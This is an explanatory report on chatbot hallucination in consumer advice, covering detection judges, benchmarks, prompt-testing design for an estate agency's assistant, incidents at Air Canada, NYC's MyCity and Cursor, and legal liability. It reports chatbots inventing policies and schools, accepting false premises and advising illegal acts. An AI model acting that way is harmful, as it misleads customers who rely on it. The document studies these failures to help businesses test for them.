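In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) built a judge for chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints against businesses. The chatbots answer from retrieved legal documents. The judge retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, summarises the conversation so far and lists doubtful statements. It then scores each statement from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4. In one chat, a user asked about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, and the chatbot gave two phone numbers that were not in the documents. The judge gave these a score of 5. It gave the chatbot's closing offer of further help a score of 1 and dropped it.

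People checked the judge's output on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot. The better of the judge's two versions caught 94% of the hallucinations, but only 54% of its flags were correct. Two existing detectors caught slightly more hallucinations, but only about 30% of their flags were correct because they often treated polite phrases and questions as false claims. The new judge's mistakes included flagging an email address the user had supplied and missing an invented street address for an airline's office in Bangalore.

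Anaokar and colleagues then used the judge to compare five designs in simulated chats.

| Design | Flags per reply, all chats pooled | Flags per reply, averaged by chat | Chats with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 0.82 | 0.79 | 60% |
| Stricter prompt | 0.77 | 0.89 | 63% |
| Separate check of each claim | 0.59 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Second pass to edit the reply | 0.45 | 0.47 | 57% |
| Work split among four specialised agents | 0.42 | 0.43 | 47% |

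The stricter prompt, with instructions to stay within the retrieved documents and avoid speculation, seems to have made little difference, since the flag rate fell slightly by one method of averaging and rose by the other. The last three designs did better, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 30 chats per design, in which case 60% and 47% would be 18 and 14 chats. Nearly half of the judge's flags were wrong in the earlier check, so a design could score better just by using fewer phrases that trigger false alarms.

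The table also shows that errors cluster in some chats. If errors occurred at random at a rate of 0.82 per reply, fewer than one in ten chats would be free of them after three replies, yet 40% of the basic chatbot's chats had no flags.

ByteDance's customer-service benchmark, OlaBench, sorts hallucinations by type. Gao, Shen and colleagues built it from real service conversations (*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, 2025). Of the 1,000 cases in its hallucination set, 481 concern factual errors, 321 the misuse of retrieved results, 144 relevance and 54 logical inconsistency.

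GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of the general models, at 16.5%, compared with 20.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the next lowest, and 34.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures probably overstate what ordinary customers would see, because the cases appear to come from situations where models tend to go wrong. The judge also agreed with human labels only 82.6% of the time. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the measured rate could exceed 17% even for an assistant that made no errors. Gao and colleagues don't report false alarms and misses separately, so readers can't use the formula above to correct the published rates.

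Their training results show why a quality score can't replace a test of factual accuracy. They first trained a commercial model on reasoning patterns and service strategies taken from the company's best human agents. Its dialogue quality score rose from 3.28 to 3.81 out of 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 23.7% to 43.9%. Later training stages, which penalised hallucination directly, brought the rate down to 19.7%. The finished model had the best overall score on the benchmark by a wide margin, but it still hallucinated more often than GPT-5.2.

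### How often human agents get it wrong

An error rate of a few per cent sounds bad for an assistant, but human agents make mistakes too. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, provides a rare comparison, using written property descriptions from Chicago. The human ones came from the listings site Zillow, and a system called AI Realtor wrote others from the listing data. GPT-4o extracted the price, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms that each description mentioned and compared them with the listing. The score was

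faithfulness = attributes stated correctly / attributes mentioned

AI Realtor's descriptions matched the listings more often than the human agents' did. When people repeated the check, they ranked the systems in much the same order on exact attributes, but not on looser ones such as the address and special features.

Much of the human shortfall came from vague wording. One agent described a home as having "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft". A check that takes 2,000 as the stated area marks this as false, although the correct figure follows in parentheses. Yang says it is debatable whether such wording counts as hallucination, but notes that some buyers complained about it. A model trained on agents' descriptions was also less exact than AI Realtor, apparently because the training weakened its tendency to copy figures from the listing.

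The comparison leaves out some errors that matter to buyers. Under the grading instructions for special features, a description can pass if it gets a good share of the real ones right, so an invented balcony could go unpenalized alongside genuine features. AI Realtor also had the listing data in its prompt, so its results are a poor guide to how an assistant without that data would perform. Writing a description is also a different task from answering a customer's question. The Alder Street agency could get a fairer baseline by sending the same 200 questions to its own staff and grading their replies by the same rules.

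### Isolating the effect of the persona

To find out what "You are a property adviser" does to accuracy, the agency has to change that sentence and nothing else. It can put the same questions to five versions of the assistant:

| Version | What the model receives besides the question |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Nothing |
| Persona only | "You are a property adviser" |
| Topic limit only | "Discuss only property in this city" |
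| Permission to abstain only | "If you don't know, say so" |
| Data only | The saved listings, map and school register |

Each version differs from the first in one respect, so any change in the results has one likely cause. But the persona might have a different effect once the assistant has data. Testing every combination of the four additions would take 16 versions, or 16,000 conversations if the agency asked each of its 200 questions five times. The agency could instead add only two versions, the full prompt with data and the same prompt without the persona. Comparing these two would show whether the agency should delete the persona sentence. The agency should also try a neutral sentence of the same length and compare how long the answers are, since roles tend to lengthen them.

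Some of the rates mean different things in different versions. An assistant without listings is right to say that it can't tell which flats are for sale, but the same reply from an assistant with listings is a needless refusal. Off-topic questions have no wrong answer unless the prompt sets a topic limit. The fairest comparisons across all five versions are therefore the number of false replies and the share of false premises that each version accepts.

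Because every version gets the same questions, the agency can focus on those where two versions differ. Suppose the persona version accepts nine false premises that the plain version rejected, and rejects three that the plain version accepted. If the persona made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so the agency would need more questions before attributing the difference to the persona. The agency also needs to check the judge on each version, since it may be more lenient with replies that sound expert. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using one set of human labels for several models, and the same caution makes sense for several prompts.

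No published study appears to have tested all five versions on the same questions about one place, but several have tested parts of the comparison. Xiao and colleagues varied the role, while Setiawan varied the passages and the instruction to abstain. Naboulsi compared a neutral prompt with one that permitted abstention, but didn't combine that permission with a role or supplied documents. Permission reduced made-up citations in every category of question, most of all for real but obscure subjects, which are probably the closest match to a small district.

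*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compared a plain prompt, an instruction to abstain, a program that blocks doubtful answers, and the instruction and program combined. In one part, the models received 100 questions with no supporting text, and any answer counted as a hallucination even if it was true. That part measured how often the models declined to answer, so the agency couldn't use it to estimate how many false statements customers would see.

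*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) made the most careful changes of wording, though it measured whether models disclose that they are AI, not whether they invent facts. It compared prompts with no persona to prompts that assigned roles such as financial adviser and neurosurgeon. It then added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt and left every other word unchanged. The method would work just as well for questions about schools.

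The effects of broader prompt changes are harder to interpret. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a long system prompt describing when not to answer made models abstain more without greatly reducing their answers to ordinary questions. The prompt also told the models that they had no tools and gave them a knowledge cutoff date, so any of these lines could have contributed. *MisleadQA* (2026) reran 959 questions with a prompt that told models to stick to the supplied text. When that text was correct and complete, the share of correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. The new prompt changed the rules on using the text, using outside knowledge and abstaining together, so the results don't show which change caused the drop. An agency that rewrites its whole prompt before retesting won't be able to tell which change affected its results either.

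## What errors have reached customers, and who answers for them?

In late 2024, a branch of the estate agency LJ Hooker advertised a rental house in Farley, New South Wales, with text written by ChatGPT. The listing promised "proximity to excellent educational institutions" and named schools that did not exist. One was named after the suburb, and a model might invent "Alder Street Primary" in the same way. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, says that the branch had not checked the listing properly. According to the OECD's incident report *LJ Hooker Apologizes for AI-Generated Real Estate Listing Error* (2024), the agency corrected the error after Guardian Australia contacted it. The report, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", describes a risk to renters but no actual loss.

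That listing was a generated advertisement, so renters could not ask it questions. In three other well-known cases, an airline, a city government and a software company ran chatbots that gave false information directly to the people they served.

### Three chatbots that stayed on topic

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a ruling by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that said customers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt paid full price for a flight each way, applied for the reduced fare and spent months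 exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

A year later the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The ruling's own line items give damages of C$670.88, because two of its additions are C$10 out.)

Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model, though people often cite the case as a hallucination. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Staff may have written the wrong reply or left an old one in place.

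New York City's MyCity chatbot, which used generative AI, opened to business owners in October 2023. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), reporters found in 2024 that it wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers, a form of government rental assistance. It also wrongly told shops they could refuse cash. Brick Underground's *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* points out that the ban on refusing tenants with vouchers covers brokers as well as landlords.

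The bot also told employers that they could take part of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Wilkins reports in Futurism that it cited the city's own payroll information and then drew a false conclusion from it. Checking that the cited page existed would not have caught the error.

The city kept the chatbot online. The Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) quotes Mayor Eric Adams conceding that its answers were "wrong in some areas". Officials improved some answers, added warnings and, according to The Markup, appeared to narrow the range of questions it accepted. By January 2026 the page included the instruction "ask an NYC government question only". The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had removed it by 4 February 2026. The Markup describes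 what would happen if businesses followed the advice, but doesn't identify one that did.

In April 2025, a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a company policy. Customers were being logged out when they switched devices, and some emailed support to ask why. The bot, signing itself "Sam", replied that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* attributes the logouts to a fault in how the software managed sessions. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some users said they were cancelling and that a co-founder apologised on Reddit.

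| Case | Topic limit | Kind of error | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LJ Hooker, 2024 | None known; a text generator | Invented schools | The agency corrected the listing |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Not known; the answer was on topic | Wrong account of a policy, cause unknown | Moffatt paid full fare and won C$812.02 |
| MyCity, 2023–2026 | Meant for business questions, later "NYC government" questions only | At least one misreading of official text | The city removed the bot |
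| Cursor, 2025 | Not known; the answer was on topic | Invented policy | Reported cancellations and an apology |

A topic limit would not have blocked any of these answers, because the three chatbots were there to explain fares, tips and login rules.

Four cases can't show how common such errors are, because the public hears only about mistakes that somebody notices and can prove. SmarterArticles points out that a renter can easily discard a flat that is over budget, but can't tell when an assistant is wrong about whether the building allows dogs or the rent includes parking. The renter may find out only after signing, and by then may not remember that the information came from a chatbot and, unlike Moffatt, may have no screenshot to prove it.

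### Field tests of consumer advice

Several organisations have graded larger numbers of answers, mostly from general chatbots. Some of the best evidence comes from questions about how to vote. As with many property questions, the answers depend on an address and a date.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), from the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, reports on seven AI tools before the 2026 midterm elections. The nonprofit commissioned the research from the firm Dewey Digital, which took its questions word for word from popular Google searches. In a sample of October answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. About a third of Claude's answers had faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

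Only 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or skipping a required step. If those were all among the 13.9% that were faulty, about 42% of the faulty answers could have done harm. Voters who asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An agency whose customers speak several languages should therefore test its assistant in each.

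For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 replies. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. In 48% of cases the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in, a question much like which school's catchment area a flat is in. Many errors came from websites that themselves seemed to contain AI-written mistakes.

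Wrong answers don't necessarily leave people less informed overall. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 election, and that there was little evidence this made people less informed. But people can get a few details wrong and still have good general political knowledge, while a tenant with a dog needs the right answer about whether a particular building bans dogs.

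Which?, the UK consumer organisation, tested six AI tools on money, legal, health and travel advice in September 2025. Its experts graded 228 answers to 40 questions, and overall scores ran from 55 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity. The scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a score of 71 doesn't mean that 71% of answers were correct. One question deliberately overstated the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, by asking how to invest a £25,000 allowance when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

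In a second test, in 2026, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. This time it published separate accuracy marks, which ranged from 58% to 67%. ChatGPT named a savings product that didn't exist and referred a user to a pensions service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, three tools gave information that didn't apply there. Perplexity, which had come first in 2025, tied for last. The questions and some of the marking had changed, so the two rankings are of little use to a consumer choosing a tool.

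Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is fair if the aim is to estimate an error rate. OpenAI said it got different results when it repeated the test with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. That may well be true, but Which? was testing the free tools as consumers might use them.

Tests of rental and property advice are smaller still. In November 2026 the estate agency 1st Avenue asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Mode what to look for when renting a flat. Loc (2026) reports in *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* that only Claude mentioned gas and electrical safety documents, and only ChatGPT mentioned pests. The agency compared what each reply covered and did not calculate an error rate. It also has a commercial interest in the finding that renters shouldn't rely on AI alone.

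In the comparison, Claude and Google differed on one important point. Claude answered that rolling tenancies had replaced fixed terms in England from 1 May 2026, while Google told the renter to check whether the contract was fixed-term or rolling. The question didn't include the flat's location. An assistant for one English city would have the country in its prompt, but it would still need current law to give the right advice.

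In *What ChatGPT Got Wrong About Real Estate Law*, Goralik (2025) tested ChatGPT on California's rules for real estate agents and found some answers partly right and others plainly wrong. Goralik is a compliance consultant, so she has an interest in showing that agents need expert help.

An agency can't use any of these figures as the error rate for its own assistant. A general chatbot can often search the whole web, including unreliable pages, while a domain-restricted assistant may have only the agency's records, or nothing to search at all, so its error rate could be higher or lower. REA Group's estimate of about 5% comes from a property product in use, but that product summarised listings and didn't answer customers' questions.

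### Why the tribunal held Air Canada responsible

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which in Canada requires proof of five things. The table lists the tribunal's findings beside the issues that might arise if the Alder Street assistant wrongly told a buyer that 12 Quay Road was in Northfield Primary's catchment area.

| What the customer must prove | Finding against Air Canada | The buyer at Quay Road |
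|---|---|---|
| The business owed a duty of care | It did, as a service provider dealing with a consumer | Less clear, because the agency usually works for the seller |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own webpage contradicted it | The official catchment map would settle this |
| The business was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Did the agency supply the map and test the answers? |
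| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another | Did the assistant tell the buyer to check? |
| The customer lost money as a result | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare | Did the buyer pay more because of the school? |

The tribunal generally measures damages as the difference between the price paid and the market value at the time of sale. If the buyer paid £310,000 for a flat worth £295,000 outside the catchment area, damages by that measure would be £15,000. A customer who lost only the time spent on a viewing would have little to claim.

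Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

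That reasoning doesn't depend on how the software works, so it should apply to language models as well as scripted replies. Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step, since earlier law had already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. But Business Law Today notes that the decision didn't come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

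The tribunal also had little evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada did not explain how it built or checked the chatbot. A business that could produce test results, chat logs and the records its assistant had used might defend itself better against a negligence claim, although it would still have to explain why the false statement reached the customer.

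### Licensed agents and consumer law

Estate agents also answer to the bodies that license them. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026), an advisory dated 17 March, tells licensees that their use of AI must meet their existing legal duties, including fair housing and consumer protection law. According to a summary in the firsttuesday Journal, a trade publication, responsibility rests with brokers and agents. An agent in California therefore can't leave responsibility for a false statement about a flat to the software company.

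Other regulators take a similar view. BCFSA, which regulates estate agents in British Columbia, warns that AI tools "guess" when their information is incomplete and that licensees could be accountable for the resulting errors. In New Zealand, the Real Estate Authority's *Generative AI Guidance for Real Estate Licensees* (2024) encourages licensees to seek their own legal or technical advice. The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors, a trade body, compares AI in its *Cautionary Tales* to an unlicensed assistant who gives callers property advice, and tells members that the licensee will face the hearing in either case.

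The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Tech Corner* says that licensees should verify every fact before sharing it with clients. That advice suits a listing like LJ Hooker's, which staff could have read before publication. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, whose replies reach customers as soon as the model finishes them. Yet the commission's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Real Estate* includes customer chatbots among the common uses of AI. An agency can check its records and test its assistant in advance, and a program can check each draft, but no person will have verified every sentence. The safest way to follow the commission's advice would be to let the assistant quote only records that staff have confirmed.

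In Australia, consumer law applies whether or not the advertiser is an estate agent. Elite Agent quotes the solicitor Emily McMullan as saying that property advertising must not be misleading or deceptive in its words, images or overall impression. By that standard, the main question about the Farley listing would be whether it misled renters, regardless of how the branch produced it. Responsibility for enforcement is split because the national consumer regulator doesn't handle laws specific to property sales and rentals, which belong to the states and territories, according to Money magazine's *AI real estate photos*.

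Someone misled about a flat by a general chatbot is in a weaker position than a customer misled by an agency's own assistant, who can at least complain to the business that made the statement. Consumers can't yet get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate financial advice, though Which? reports that the Mills Review, commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, discussed whether they could.

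### Whether a disclaimer protects the business

Businesses commonly warn customers that an assistant can make mistakes. MyCity did so even before reporters exposed its errors, with a notice on its page that the bot might sometimes produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The City (2024) reports that MyCity later strengthened the warning, telling visitors to double-check every answer and not to use the replies "as legal or professional advice". Since the bot's job was to explain the city's rules to business owners, the new warning told them not to rely on it for its main purpose.

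Air Canada's chatbot linked directly to the correct policy in its reply, which gave the airline a better defence than a general warning would have. The tribunal was still not persuaded, and Rivers wrote that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The tribunal did not decide whether a contract term could have protected Air Canada. The airline referred to terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never supplied the relevant text, so that defence failed for lack of proof. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024) reproduces an email whose writer asks what the terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer.

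A specific warning might still help a business by making it less reasonable for customers to rely on its assistant's answer. Suppose the Alder Street assistant says, "I don't have the current catchment map, so please confirm this with the school." A buyer who ignores that warning has a weaker claim than one who saw only small print saying that AI can make mistakes. But an assistant that can produce the specific warning could also decline to guess, which would protect both the buyer and the business better.

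Advertising an assistant as reliable can undo the effect of a warning, because the company will find it harder to argue that customers should have doubted the answers. CoStar's chief executive described the assistant on its site Apartments.com as "a trusted rental advisor", and RentCafe promises that its assistant never makes up a price.

Disclaimers also seem unlikely to satisfy a regulator. The licensing bodies tell agents to check what they publish, and a disclaimer doesn't replace that check. Stewart Bunn tells Money magazine that AI-altered property photos in Australia carry a real risk "even if a disclaimer is included" when a reasonable buyer could rely on the alteration. Bunn was discussing images, but his reasoning seems to apply to an invented school too.

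### The businesses' side

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all told Which? that their tools link to sources, remind users to check answers or are no substitute for professional advice. It seems reasonable to expect users of a general chatbot to do some checking. It is less reasonable for an estate agency to expect this of its customers, because the agency chose the subject, put its name on the assistant and has better access to the facts than they do.

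Staff can also mislead customers, sometimes by omission. On the day Moffatt used the chatbot, Moffatt also phoned Air Canada to ask how large the bereavement discount was. According to the ruling, there was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could claim it after travelling. A comparison between assistants and staff should also count the customers who get a correct answer from an assistant when the office is closed.

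Mayor Adams defended MyCity by saying that public use would reveal its problems and the city would fix them. Developers do improve software this way, and some of the bot's answers got better. But in the meantime, business owners who used it risked breaking the law by following its advice. The city could have tested the bot privately with the same questions the reporters used.

Agencies may also depend on a supplier for the assistant itself. EliseAI, which sells leasing assistants, says its platform is used for roughly one in six US apartments, according to SmarterArticles. A fault in such a product could mislead the customers of many landlords at once, and an individual landlord may have little power to inspect or change the model. Landlords therefore have reason to negotiate who pays for errors, but under the reasoning in Moffatt, a landlord would still be responsible for the answers given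 on its website.

Some businesses may accept the risk because the amounts at stake are small. If a staff reply costs C$5, automating 1,000 questions saves C$5,000, enough to pay six awards the size of Moffatt's. Few customers will spend more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, so an airline might save money even if its chatbot makes mistakes fairly often. But for an agency selling homes, a single £15,000 claim over a school catchment could cost more than the assistant saves in a year.
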